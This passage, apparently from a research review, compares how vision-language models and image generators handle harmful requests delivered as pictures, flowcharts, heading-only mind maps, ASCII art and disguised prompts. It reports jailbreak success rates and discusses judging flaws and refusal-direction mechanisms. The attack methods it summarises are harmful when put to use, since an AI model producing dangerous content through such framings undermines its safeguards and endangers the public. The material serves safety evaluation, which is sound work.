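| | Picture | 45.8% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, coded message | Text | 33.0% | 2.0% | 59.5% | 61% |
| | Picture | 20.3% | 12.8% | 61.6% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddles | Text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 22.2% | 35% |
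| | Picture | 25.8% | 67.8% | 5.4% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddles | Text | 27.1% | 38.1% | 33.8% | 55% |
| | Picture | 12.4% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 56% |

For coded messages, adjusting for misread requests strengthens the evidence of a gap between pictures and text. Qwen3-VL-32B gave full answers about equally often in both formats, but only because it misread more of the pictures. When it read the request correctly, it was more likely to comply with a picture than with text. Claude Haiku 4.5 misread more than a third of the coded pictures but still gave over three times as many full answers to pictures as to text.

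The results for the riddles are less clear. Qwen3-VL-235B complied equally often in both formats once it had solved the puzzle, so misunderstanding explains all of text's higher compliance rate. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it explains only part, because the rate after the adjustment is still 35% for text and 17% for pictures.

These adjusted figures are rough. The requests that a model understands in picture form may be simpler than the ones it misreads. The judges also disagreed more often about misunderstandings than about anything else, and they might have mistaken an evasive answer for a misunderstanding.

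If Qwen3-VL-235B solved every visual riddle and otherwise behaved the same, its rate of full answers would rise from 17% to 56%. But better vision could also produce more refusals, because a model has to understand a dangerous request to refuse it. Attacks using coded pictures succeeded 97.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model.

In the swap tests, much of Qwen3-VL-235B's difficulty came from the puzzle itself rather than from reading the pictures. It misunderstood 60% of the text versions, compared with 64% and 50% of the two picture versions.

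### Older picture attacks on newer models

Azulay and colleagues also retested five older picture attacks on their six models. FigStep's best-of-five success rate was 3.8% on GPT-5.2, between 10% and 12% on both Gemini models and Qwen3-VL-32B, 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B. The average across the six was about 22%, compared with 82.5% for the open models of 2023.

The two averages are not directly comparable. Gong and colleagues used questions written by GPT-4 and had people grade the answers. Some of the questions asked for legal, financial or medical advice, which models often gave anyway. The retest used HarmBench requests and a panel of judge models. But easier questions are unlikely to explain most of the drop. On the seven more clearly harmful topics in the 2023 study, FigStep still succeeded 77% of the time against a model built on Llama 2, which answered only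 5% of the same questions in plain text.

Progress against the old attacks has been uneven. On Claude Haiku 4.5, FigStep did better than any of the four new picture attacks, more than two years after its publication, while the other old attacks reached at most 11.5%. None of the five old attacks exceeded 10.8% on GPT-5.2, but one still reached 60.8% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The retest had no text versions of these attacks, so it shows how well the models resist them but not how much the pictures contribute.

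Tests of later models have the same limitation. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) ran ready-made picture attacks against several leading models in June 2026. One attack, which disguises the request as altered text inside an image, succeeded 84.6% of the time on GPT-5.5, 43.4% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.6% on Claude Opus 4.8. Another, which surrounds the request with distracting images, succeeded 83.2%, 66.2% and 78.5% of the time, respectively. The researchers caution that their automated judge often found harmful material inside longer, mostly harmless answers, and that the rates are better for comparing models than as absolute measures.

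OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of forbidden requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra, released in the second half of 2026, generally gave safe answers more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test does not pair each request with a version in words alone, so it can't show whether the gap between the formats has narrowed. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are newer than the models in the matched comparisons.

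## Tests with flowcharts, mind maps and tables as the input

A flowchart that shows the stages of a process already contains part of the answer. A success rate for flowcharts can therefore count both responses that reveal something dangerous and responses that only repeat dangerous material from the chart.

Suppose a customer gives the bakery's chatbot a flowchart with all eight steps of the lemon cake recipe, and the chatbot writes them out as a numbered list. The chatbot has broken its rule, but the customer has learned nothing. If the flowchart contained only the cake's name and blank boxes, and the chatbot filled them in correctly, the customer would have learned the secret recipe. A judge that reads only the request and the answer would score both as full successes.

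### Charts that show the steps

*Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak* (Zou, Li and Chen, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. Two PhD students drew flowcharts by hand for 70 harmful requests, and the researchers asked seven models to explain the charts in more detail. A trained classifier counted 92.8% of GPT-4o's answers and 70% of GPT-4V's as successful jailbreaks. The rates for the five open models ranged from 17.1% to 84.3%.

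Zou and colleagues also had an image generator draw charts for the same 70 requests. The rate fell to 17.1% for GPT-4o and 28.6% for GPT-4V. They attribute the difference to the hand-made charts matching the requests much more closely. That is plausible, but a chart that doesn't match the request also fails to supply the steps, so either could explain the drop. Without a test of the same material as typed text, the 92.8% also doesn't show what the drawing added.

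*FC-Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated the process and included typed versions. A separate language model wrote up to ten steps for each of 50 requests, and software drew each request and its steps as a flowchart in three layouts. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | Request typed | Request and steps typed | One flowchart | Any of three flowcharts |
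| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 8% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2% | 36% | 76% | 94% |
| LLaVA-Next | 6% | 16% | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 0% | 84% | 90% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0% | 6% | 68% | 90% |

The researchers emphasise the last column, but it allows three tries with the charts. A single flowchart is a fairer comparison with the typed versions, and it still did far better than the same steps in text on four of the seven models. It had little or no effect on the Claude and GPT models. The abstract gives a top rate of 96%, but the paper's results reach 98% for Gemini 1.5 Flash with shorter charts. Turning each chart into a three-second video gave rates of 86% to 88% on three models that accept video.

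The typeface mattered for some models. Zhang and colleagues redrew the charts in five typefaces that people find hard to read. The success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose with all five, from 4% (2 requests) to between 8% and 28% (14 requests). The rate for GPT-4o mini rose to as much as 20%, while GPT-4o's stayed the same or fell slightly. The words and layout were the same in every version, so Claude's refusals must have depended partly on the typeface. The researchers also tried several defences, one of which nearly eliminated the successes but made the models less useful for ordinary tasks.

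### Whether the chart or the model supplied the dangerous content

The team that won the ATLAS Challenge 2025, a contest in jailbreaking vision-language models, criticized *FC-Attack* in the contest's report, *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It said the charts already contained a lot of harmful content. The team thought the attack mainly exploited the models' ability to read text in images, "rather than inducing the model itself to generate harmful outputs".

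If the team is right, the success rate still measures how often a model failed to refuse, because elaborating on a chart about making a weapon is a failure whoever wrote the steps. But the danger depends on what the user gains, and the success rate is at best an upper limit on how often the model gave new help. If half of the successes on Gemini 1.5 Flash added nothing important, the rate of new help would be 47%, not 94%. Readers can't work out the real fraction from the published rates, because the judge scored whole answers rather than only the parts missing from the chart.

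*FC-Attack* came out before the objection but partly answers it. Zhang and colleagues say that the information in their charts was only partly harmful and that the models added more harmful details. They also tested charts cut down to a single step. Counting an attack as successful if any of three charts worked, the success rate fell from 94% to 86% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 92% to 70% on LLaVA-Next, from 90% to 82% on InternVL-2.5, and from 90% to 88% on Qwen2-VL. With so little to copy, a detailed answer would have to come mostly from the model. This is decent evidence against pure copying if GPT-4o, which judged the answers, marked down those that only restated the one step.

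The winning team's own charts are a better test of what models will supply, because they contained the harmful request and some general stages but no dangerous detail. With a simple typed instruction beside the chart, the attack succeeded on 125 of 150 requests with Qwen2-VL-7B and 126 of 150 with InternVL2-8B, according to a judge model the team set up itself. The Qwen2-VL-7B rate, 83%, is almost the same as the 84% that one of *FC-Attack*'s charts achieved on that model. The requests and judges were different, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Still, models evidently give harmful answers even when the chart doesn't contain them. The objection is a fair criticism of how *FC-Attack* measured success, but it doesn't show that flowcharts are harmless.

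The newest flowchart results have the same problem. In June 2026, Gallivanone and colleagues repeated the *FC-Attack* method with 1,100 charts, using an open model altered so that it wouldn't refuse to write the steps. The table includes their two categories closest to dangerous technical requests.

| Model | All requests | Safety and physical harm | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 69% | 89% |
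| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | 49% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 15% | 67% |

Anyone who can repeat this test already has a set of steps from the altered model. The tested model adds to the danger only if it corrects those steps or fills in what is missing, and the rates do not measure how often it did so. Some of the harmful passages that the judge found in mostly harmless answers could also have been copied from the chart.

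The rates of 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67% for Claude Opus 4.8 do not show that Claude has become less safe, because the 2026 test used different judges and covered a much wider range of requests, including legal advice and copyright. Comparisons within the 2026 test are more reliable. Gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, had a rate of 19% overall and 2% for safety and physical harm, lower than any of the commercial models in the table. The rate for Qwen3.6-27B, another open model of similar size, was 77%.

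### Charts that contain only headings

*Models as Lego Builders* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented for the computer vision conference CVPR, avoided most of this difficulty. Its charts contain a topic and some innocent-looking headings, and the model has to write the content, so any dangerous instructions in the answer came from the model.

The tests used mind maps, tables and sunburst diagrams, which arrange headings in rings around a centre. Each request got one try. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the three chart types for 216 requests from one benchmark.

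| Model | Plain request | Charts with headings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 65–69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.5% | 70–74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 49–52% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 0.9% | 59–71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.9% | 85–88% |
| InternVL-3-9B | 2.3% | 87–92% |

On a second benchmark of 350 requests, the charts succeeded between 51% and 81% of the time. These models are all at least a generation old, but the gap between the plain requests and the charts is too large for scoring errors to explain.

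The paper's supplement also compares this attack with a rival that jumbles the picture and the text. On a sample of 70 requests to GPT-4o, this attack succeeded on 62.9% and the rival on 28.6%. Because both figures are for attacks, they don't show how much the chart added to the plain request. The comparison also gave the rival only one try, although it was designed to make several. With ten tries, it succeeded on 37.1%.

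In *Models as Lego Builders*, a safety classifier decided which answers counted as successes. As a check, people labelled 70 answers and counted 61.4% as successes, while the classifier counted 67.1%. The two agreed on 82.9% of the answers. These figures imply that the classifier wrongly counted 8 answers as successes and missed 4, so its errors partly cancelled out and its success rate was only slightly too high.

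The usefulness of the answers is less clear. A second judge rated their harmfulness from 0 to 10, but it was instructed to give high marks for relevant details even if they were fictional or would not work. In some of the failures, the model gave a general, educational answer or refused, as GPT-4o tended to do on the most sensitive topics. In others, the request was too long or complicated for the headings to convey it.

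### How much the diagram adds to the text

A chart normally comes with typed instructions, and making one usually means rewording the request. Several of the studies tested versions with and without the diagram, which helps separate the effect of the diagram from the effect of the wording.

| Test | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o: headings typed, then in a mind map | 54% | 63% |
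| ATLAS winners, Qwen2-VL-7B: words in a single box, then a flowchart | 92% | 100% |
| ATLAS winners, InternVL2-8B: the same comparison | 97% | 99% |
| ATLAS runners-up, average of both models: no flowchart, then a flowchart | 76% | 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL: plain words in an image, then a flowchart | 32% | 88% |

For GPT-4o, most of the increase in successes came from rewording the requests. None of the 70 plain requests in the sample succeeded. Breaking them into headings and typing those as text produced 38 successes, putting the headings into a mind map produced 44, and making small random changes to the layout produced 48. The last two increases, of six and four requests, could easily be due to chance. The kind of diagram also made little difference, with five designs each producing between 45 and 50 successes.

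The contest entries also relied heavily on text. The winners raised their success rates from about 83% to nearly 100% by adding familiar text jailbreak techniques to the typed instructions, without changing the kind of chart. That left little room for the flowchart to make a difference, so the small gains in the table may understate what a diagram can do alone. The runners-up gained more from their charts. In the contest's second phase, which had harder requests and a third model, they raised their score from 63% to 89% by making part of the chart more prominent and adding more guidance to it.

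Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL with images that showed the same written steps in different layouts. The attack succeeded 32% of the time with plain words, 50% with the words in boxes, and 88% with arrows joining the boxes. The model could have copied the steps from any version, so copying can't easily explain the increase. But the test covered one small model and 50 requests, and the researchers did not publish the same comparison for GPT-4o or Claude, against which their flowcharts succeeded much less often.

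These results are compatible if a diagram matters mostly when the accompanying text does little to get past a refusal. Nobody has tested that directly. A direct test would combine weak and strong wording with both plain images and diagrams, using the same requests and models.

### Drawings made of text characters

ArtPrompt, a 2024 attack, replaces the revealing words in a request with drawings made of keyboard characters. The drawing hides a word but supplies none of the answer, so the objection to *FC-Attack* does not apply. *ArtPerception* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArtPrompt could need up to 150 tries per request, which makes its success rate hard to compare with that of a single flowchart.

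Yang and colleagues reduced this to one harmful request by first testing, with harmless words, how well each model reads such drawings. That count excludes the preliminary tests. They report that their attack worked on four open models and on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

Models often read such drawings poorly, which limits the attack. *Perceptual Gaps* reports consistent results, although it tested random strings, which are harder to identify than a hidden word because a model can also guess the word from the rest of the sentence.

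## Tests of image generators asked to draw the answer

When someone asks for dangerous instructions as a picture, an image generator may refuse, draw them in full, draw an outline without the details, or draw only the text of the question. Three studies from 2026 counted these outcomes differently, and their results seem to conflict at first. GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, refused about 5% of the requests in one study and apparently every plain request in another.

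### Refusals and harmful pictures in FVH-Bench

The test by Zhu and colleagues, in October 2026, covered the most generators. They used GPT-5.4 to draft 750 requests, each combining one of their five harmful functions with one of ten areas of risk. The areas include physical hazards, chemical and biological risks, bad medical advice, financial fraud, forged credentials and hate. Five people then reviewed every request that passed an automated check, and the 669 requests approved by at least four of them were kept.

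The reviewers checked that each request had a clear harmful purpose, but not whether any generator would carry it out. The researchers therefore did not select requests for their ability to get past safeguards, which makes the low refusal rates more convincing.

| Generator | Refused | Average realization score (1 to 5) | Scoring above 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.93 | 95% |
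| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59% | 4.91 | 92% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.59 | 62% |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84% | 4.67 | 71% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 2.69% | 3.93 | 25% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.84 | 86% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.37 | 38% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 4.56 | 59% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.76 | 79% |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90% | 3.83 | 22% |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.68 | 17% |

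The generators refused 2.45% of requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, 36 of the 669. The realization score, which measures how fully a picture shows the requested harm, averaged 4.46 out of 5.

GPT Image 2's refusal rate and its share of pictures scoring above 4 add up to exactly 100% before rounding. Zhu and colleagues describe the last column as a share of the pictures they assessed, which would mean that about 90% of all requests to the model led to a high-scoring picture. If the column instead shows a share of all requests, the figure is 95%, and every picture the model drew scored above 4.

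A low realization score can reflect poor drawing ability rather than caution. The two Wan models had the lowest scores even though they refused least often, and they were also the worst at drawing what the requests described. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful picture stories, found that some older generators produced fewer hateful stories in Chinese than in English, mainly because they garbled the Chinese characters.

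Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 11 generators between how well a generator followed requests in general and its average realization score. They conclude that better generators tend to produce more complete harmful pictures. That is probably true, but both scores rise when a picture contains what was requested, so the strong correlation is partly a result of how the scores are defined.

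### Guidance for dangerous actions

The FVH-Bench function closest to a dangerous technical request is helping someone carry out a harmful action. The average realization score for each function was between 4.50 and 4.63, so generators drew dangerous guidance about as completely as they drew fake records or misleading advertisements.

Zhu and colleagues do not report a separate refusal rate for this function. It is one of the two most common in the benchmark, so it probably accounts for at least a fifth of the requests, or about 134. Even if all 36 of GPT Image 2's refusals were in this group, the model would have refused only about a quarter of those requests.

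The group covers much more than technical instructions. Published examples include a reference sheet on getting past a building's access controls and a hospital-style decision chart that tells people with potentially serious symptoms to stay at home. The chart is dangerous because its advice is wrong, and drawing it requires no specialist knowledge. Bad medical advice is the largest of the ten areas of risk. The paper doesn't give separate refusal rates for chemical and biological requests.

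A bigger problem is that the requests leave out the most dangerous details. GPT-5.4 drafted them under instructions to use placeholders for sensitive material, and a picture can get the top realization score of 5 by reproducing those placeholders. Suppose someone asks for a poster of the bakery's secret lemon cake recipe, with boxes labelled "ingredient 1" and "oven temperature". A generator that draws the poster exactly as described could score 5, although nobody could bake the cake from it.

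The average of 4.46 therefore shows that generators draw harmful material as described, but not how much dangerous knowledge they add. This matters most for guidance on dangerous actions, where the missing details may be the only part that is hard to find. The researchers also rated how usable the pictures were, on a scale on which placeholders can lose points, and those ratings were lower.

Placeholders may also have reduced refusals, because they leave less for a safeguard to detect. A generator that draws a poster with blank boxes might refuse to draw one with the boxes filled in.

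Zhu and colleagues found that image generators rarely refuse this kind of request. They did not ask chatbots to answer the same requests in words, so their results can't show whether asking for a picture gets past a refusal that a text request would have met.

### The same requests answered in words and as pictures

In *TY=>0* (July 2026), Xie, Zeng and colleagues compared text and image responses from a Gemini model that can produce both. They took 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection written for testing chatbots, and sent each one twice, once asking for text and once for an image. They classified each response as a refusal or as compliance.

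The model complied more often with the image requests in all eight categories of harm, by an average of 43.8 percentage points. Out of 400 requests, that is about 175 more, far too many to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that safety training on text answers does not reliably carry over to text inside generated images.

But the two versions asked for different things. The image version asked for a picture containing only the words of the request, which at the bakery would be like asking for a card that reads "How do you make the lemon cake?" A generator that draws the card has complied without revealing the recipe. The text version is more naturally read as a request for the recipe itself.

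Some of the 43.8 points may therefore come from images that only copy the question. Counting those images as successful jailbreaks is the same kind of mistake as counting a translated question as one. A drawing of a dangerous question can still break a company's rules, particularly if the words are hateful or threatening, but it doesn't give anyone instructions.

Ying and colleagues tested the same Gemini model under its other name, Nano Banana 2, so their results give a rough idea of how much copying there was. On 50 AdvBench requests, they found relevant, harmful text in 30% of the pictures they asked for. The rate was the same when they explicitly asked for a written answer inside the picture. Xie and colleagues' image compliance rate must have been at least 43.8%, because the text rate cannot be below zero. At least some of the responses that Xie and colleagues counted as compliant probably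 wouldn't have met Ying and colleagues' standard.

A real difference could remain even without the copied questions. If the model refused nearly every request for text, and about 30% of the pictures contained harmful answers, the gap would be close to 30 percentage points. Xie and colleagues do not publish enough detail to calculate the actual gap, and they tested only one model, with one attempt per request.

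Researchers could test whether copying explains the gap in two simple ways. They could read the pictures and count only those that answer the request. They could also add a third version that asks the model to type the request back word for word. If the model typed the words as readily as it drew them, the gap would be due to copying rather than the change of modality.

### Why the rates for plain requests disagree

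Xie and colleagues also gave four image generators the requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT in plain form. This time they used a stricter test, in which GPT-5 rated each picture from 0 to 5 for how severe and actionable its harmful content was, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. Ying and colleagues had tested seven generators in April 2026 and counted any picture with relevant, harmful text as a success.

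The table shows the generators that appear in FVH-Bench and in at least one of the other studies' tests of plain requests. Where there are two figures, they are for the two sets of requests each team used.

| Generator | Refused, Zhu and colleagues | Plain requests that succeeded, Ying and colleagues | Plain requests that succeeded, Xie and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | Not tested | 0% and 0% |
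| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.6% | 24% and 21% | Not tested |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.5% | 26% and 21% | 12% and 15% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.0% | 30% and 24% | Not tested |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.5% | Not tested | 29% and 34% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.9% | 34% and 28% | Not tested |

Plain requests succeeded between 19% and 34% of the time on the seven generators Ying and colleagues tested. In Xie and colleagues' study, the rate was zero for GPT Image 2 and between 9% and 34% for the other three generators. At first, both results seem inconsistent with generators refusing only 2% or 3% of requests.

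Scoring explains much of the difference for Google's Nano Banana Pro. Xie and colleagues also rated how closely each picture matched the meaning of the request, again from 0 to 5, and Nano Banana Pro averaged 3.38 on AdvBench. Refusals appear to have counted as 0, in which case the model must have drawn at least two thirds of the requests. Only 12% counted as successes, so most of its failures were pictures that didn't contain severe, actionable text. A plain request often doesn't mention writing, so a generator given "How do you make the lemon cake?" may draw only a cake.

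GPT Image 2 averaged 0.00 for both harm and matching the request, on both sets of requests. Scoring can't explain this result; the model most likely refused every request.

The two benchmarks cover different risks, which may explain part of the conflict. AdvBench consists largely of openly criminal or abusive requests, while FVH-Bench has many requests for misleading medical leaflets, notices and forged records. A safeguard could reasonably be stricter about AdvBench's requests.

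GPT Image 2's behaviour can vary widely within a single area of risk. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images with animal-like characters, it produced a picture for only 66.6% of plain requests. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, where the hateful meaning emerged over several pictures, its failure rate was only 6.2%. Some of those failures may have been technical, and neither study concerns dangerous instructions, but the results suggest that the way a user expresses a harmful request matters as well as the type of harm.

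Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence on wording. When they disguised the AdvBench requests without revising them in response to the results, the success rate on GPT Image 2 rose from 0% to 62%. The generator, the source of the requests and the judge stayed the same, so the change in wording was enough to produce the increase.

The FVH-Bench requests are more like those disguised requests than like AdvBench's. A language model wrote them as detailed descriptions of a document, screen or poster, with placeholders for the most sensitive parts. GPT Image 2's safeguards probably detect a blunt request for something criminal much better than a description of a harmful document. Nobody has confirmed this by sending the generator both kinds of request about the same harms and scoring them the same way.

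Ying and colleagues also report higher rates for Nano Banana Pro than Xie and colleagues do, although both teams used AdvBench. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues' later study used stricter scoring. Another is chance, because Ying and colleagues' 26% rate represents only 13 successes in 50 AdvBench requests.

These differences can reverse the ranking of generators. GPT Image 2 looks like the safest of the four in Xie and colleagues' test of plain requests, but it produced the most complete harmful pictures in FVH-Bench. Seedream 5.0 Lite had the highest success rate for plain requests in the first test, but one of the lower realization scores in the second. Generators with strict safeguards do well in a test that depends mainly on refusals, but when nearly every request gets through, the scores mostly reflect drawing skill.

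Ying and colleagues tried asking for the answer in writing within the picture, a small change that an ordinary user might make. Averaged over all seven generators and both sets of requests, the success rate rose only from 26.5% for the request on its own to 28.7%.

### Rates against attackers who revise their requests

Both teams also developed adaptive attacks that disguise the request. Ying and colleagues' attack succeeded on 65.57% of requests on average, ranging from 42% for GPT Image 1 on AdvBench to 91% for Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 on the other set. Its success rate against OpenAI's two generators was below 60% on both sets.

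Xie and colleagues reported higher rates, between 91% and 97% for every combination of generator and request set. Their attack needed fewer than three revision rounds on average. It cost less than four US cents per request on GPT Image 2.

These rates are upper bounds on how often the attacks obtained real help. Neither team checked whether the instructions in the pictures were correct, and many of the requests had nothing to do with dangerous technical knowledge. Ying and colleagues' two sets include requests about misinformation, discrimination, theft and defamation.

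Xie and colleagues used GPT-5's score both to decide when to stop their attack and to judge whether it succeeded, which adds another source of error. The attack stops as soon as GPT-5 gives a picture at least 4 out of 5, so if it overrates a useless picture, the search ends and the attempt is wrongly counted as a success. They report that a manual review agreed with GPT-5 more than 95% of the time, so this probably didn't inflate the success rates by much. Ying and colleagues avoided the problem by using one model to guide the revisions and another to judge the results.

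A better attack could exceed these rates. Ying and colleagues' attack succeeded on 68% to 70% of requests to Nano Banana Pro. Three months later, Xie and colleagues reported success rates of 95% to 96% on the same generator, using a stricter definition of success.

In both Ying and colleagues' and Xie and colleagues' attacks, most of the increase in success over a plain request came from disguising the request, and the rest came from revising it over repeated tries. Ying and colleagues' attack succeeded on 59% of one set of requests to Qwen-Image without revision and on 71% with up to two rounds of revision. Xie and colleagues' attack on GPT Image 2 had a success rate of 62% without revision and 95% with it.

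Xie and colleagues also sent the disguised requests they had developed on one generator, unchanged, to the other three. These succeeded 57% to 83% of the time. GPT Image 2 had the lowest rates, at 57% to 68%, but these were still far above the 0% for plain requests. So an attacker wouldn't always need to revise a request for each generator.

It is unclear how much of the weakness is specific to pictures. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an older adaptive attack designed for text chatbots had an average success rate of about 81% across the four image generators. Neither team sent its disguised requests to a comparable chatbot and asked for the answer as text. If the chatbot had answered just as often, the disguise alone would explain the attacks' success. Both teams tested separate filters placed before or after the generators, and many of the attacks still got through.

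### OpenAI's tests of its own generators

OpenAI has published results for its complete systems, including their filters. In April 2026, it tested Images 2.0 with requests designed to produce pictures that break its rules. Before filtering, 22.0% of 3,112 pictures broke the rules. In thinking mode, the rate was 6.7%, which OpenAI attributes to that mode's extra safety training. After filtering, about 99% of outcomes were safe in both modes.

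In September, OpenAI compared Images 2.0 with the two versions of Images 2.5. Users would have seen an unsafe picture for 1.64% of requests with Images 2.0, and for 1.09% and 1.41% with the two versions of Images 2.5. The category closest to dangerous technical requests covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Its rates were 2.45% for Images 2.0 and 2.86% and 3.27% for Images 2.5, which is consistent with six, seven and eight unsafe pictures from 245 requests. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the generators in the share of unsafe pictures shown.

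OpenAI's wrongdoing results differ greatly from those on FVH-Bench. OpenAI counted 87.8% of the results from Images 2.0 as safe pictures and said its filters blocked another 9.8%. On FVH-Bench, Zhu and colleagues gave nearly every picture from the same model a high score for realizing the requested harm. The two tests used different requests and measured different things. OpenAI's judge checked for violations of company policy, and a fake notice filled with placeholders might not violate that policy even if it matched an FVH-Bench request perfectly.

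OpenAI used a fixed set of requests, so its results don't show how the system would perform against someone who revises their requests. OpenAI also tested the generator together with a particular set of safeguards. Xie and colleagues reached GPT Image 2 through the developer API, which may not apply exactly the same checks as ChatGPT. None of the three outside studies tested Images 2.5 or Images 2.6.

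### Drawings written as code

All the tests above involve images made of pixels. A search found no tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests for SVG or other drawing code, though some may exist.

Research on code that produces drawings has concentrated on quality. *Beyond NL2Code*, a survey from June 2026, reviews benchmarks for SVG, diagrams and computer-aided design, in which code describes a three-dimensional object. These benchmarks test, for example, whether a drawing looks right and whether its code is sensibly structured and easy to edit. Editable code could matter for safety because a user could correct a wrong label or add a missing step without asking the model again.

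Developers of these tools may see little reason for safety tests. *VFIG* (2026) describes a model that converts scientific figures into SVG, and its developers considered safeguards against misuse unnecessary because the model does not generate natural images, faces or other high-risk content. This is fairly reasonable for a tool that redraws an existing figure, because the user already has the information. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot, which can also supply the diagram's contents.

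Refusal rates for drawing code might be close to those for text, because a language model writes both. A fair test would ask one model for the same answers as text, as drawing code and as an image. The judge would need to see the finished drawing as well as the code.

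## Experiments on why safety training only partly carries over to pictures

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a model might comply with a dangerous request despite its safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and an attacker can word a request so that these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, where safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand, as when nearly all the training examples for safety are typed text.

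The researchers used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in early 2023. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests adapted from the developers' own safety tests. When the researchers altered the conflicting instructions so that they no longer discouraged refusal, those attacks stopped working on GPT-4.

Adding pictures to safety training should help if the problem is mismatched generalization, but if the problem is competing objectives, the conflict could remain no matter how many pictures the training includes. Both explanations can apply at once. For example, a chart with empty boxes is an unusual kind of request, and it also sets the model's training to complete tasks against its training to refuse.

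Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem. A more capable model understands more kinds of input, so the mismatch can grow unless safety training expands to cover them.

### How a picture can lead to a refusal

In the usual kind of vision-language model, a picture goes through these steps:

1. The image encoder and the connector turn the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers, in the form that the language model uses for words.
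2. The language model reads the picture's vectors and the typed words' vectors as one sequence.
3. In each layer of the language model, every position in the sequence takes in information from earlier positions. This is how "How is this made?" can become linked to a photograph of a lemon cake.
4. At the end of the sequence, the model chooses the first word of its answer, which is often where a refusal begins.

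According to *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025), developers usually train such a system in two stages. They first train the connector to help describe pictures, then train the connector and the language model together on questions about pictures. Neither stage normally includes much safety training, so the system's safety depends on what the language model learned from text.

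Researchers can measure part of that learning as a "refusal direction":

r = average vector for harmful requests − average vector for harmless requests

The more closely the model's vector at the end of a request points along r, the stronger the refusal signal. A picture could fail to produce a refusal because its meaning never reaches the language model, or because the meaning arrives but doesn't move the vector far enough along r.

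*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) tested whether a refusal direction found with text also works for pictures. It reports that strengthening this direction inside three open models made them refuse more unsafe pictures, but also some safe ones. Before any correction, both safe and unsafe pictures lay towards the refusal side, and subtracting the average picture vector separated them. This suggests that the models represent the danger in a picture, but in a form that does not fully match what they learned from text.

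Even a blank image can affect whether a model refuses a request. In the blank-image study, Zhang and colleagues usually placed the image after the typed request. The models read from left to right, so an image in that position could not change how they processed the request, but it still changed how often they refused. Blocking later positions from taking in information from the image removed all or part of this effect in four of the five models tested. In one model, the researchers added the internal change caused by the image to 100 requests without images, and refusals rose by 21. Removing that change from requests with images reduced refusals by 17. A random change of the same size had neither effect.

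### Whether the text or the picture decides

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models with 472 harmful requests, varying the typed question and the picture separately. The table shows average refusal rates, calculated from their results for each model.

| Typed question | No picture | Harmful picture | Harmful words in a picture |
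| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly harmful | 93% | 91% | 89% |
| Harmless and unrelated | 3% | 18% | 29% |
| Neutral, about the activity in the picture | Not in their main results | 65% | 88% |

The models seldom refused a harmless question because of a harmful picture, which is usually the right behaviour. For example, a customer who uploads a photograph of the secret cake and asks for the bakery's opening hours should get an answer.

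The bottom row is the best test of picture input because the typed question reveals nothing harmful. The models still refused 88% of these questions when the picture contained harmful words, only slightly fewer than when users typed the request openly. Refusal learned from text therefore carried over well to writing in a picture.

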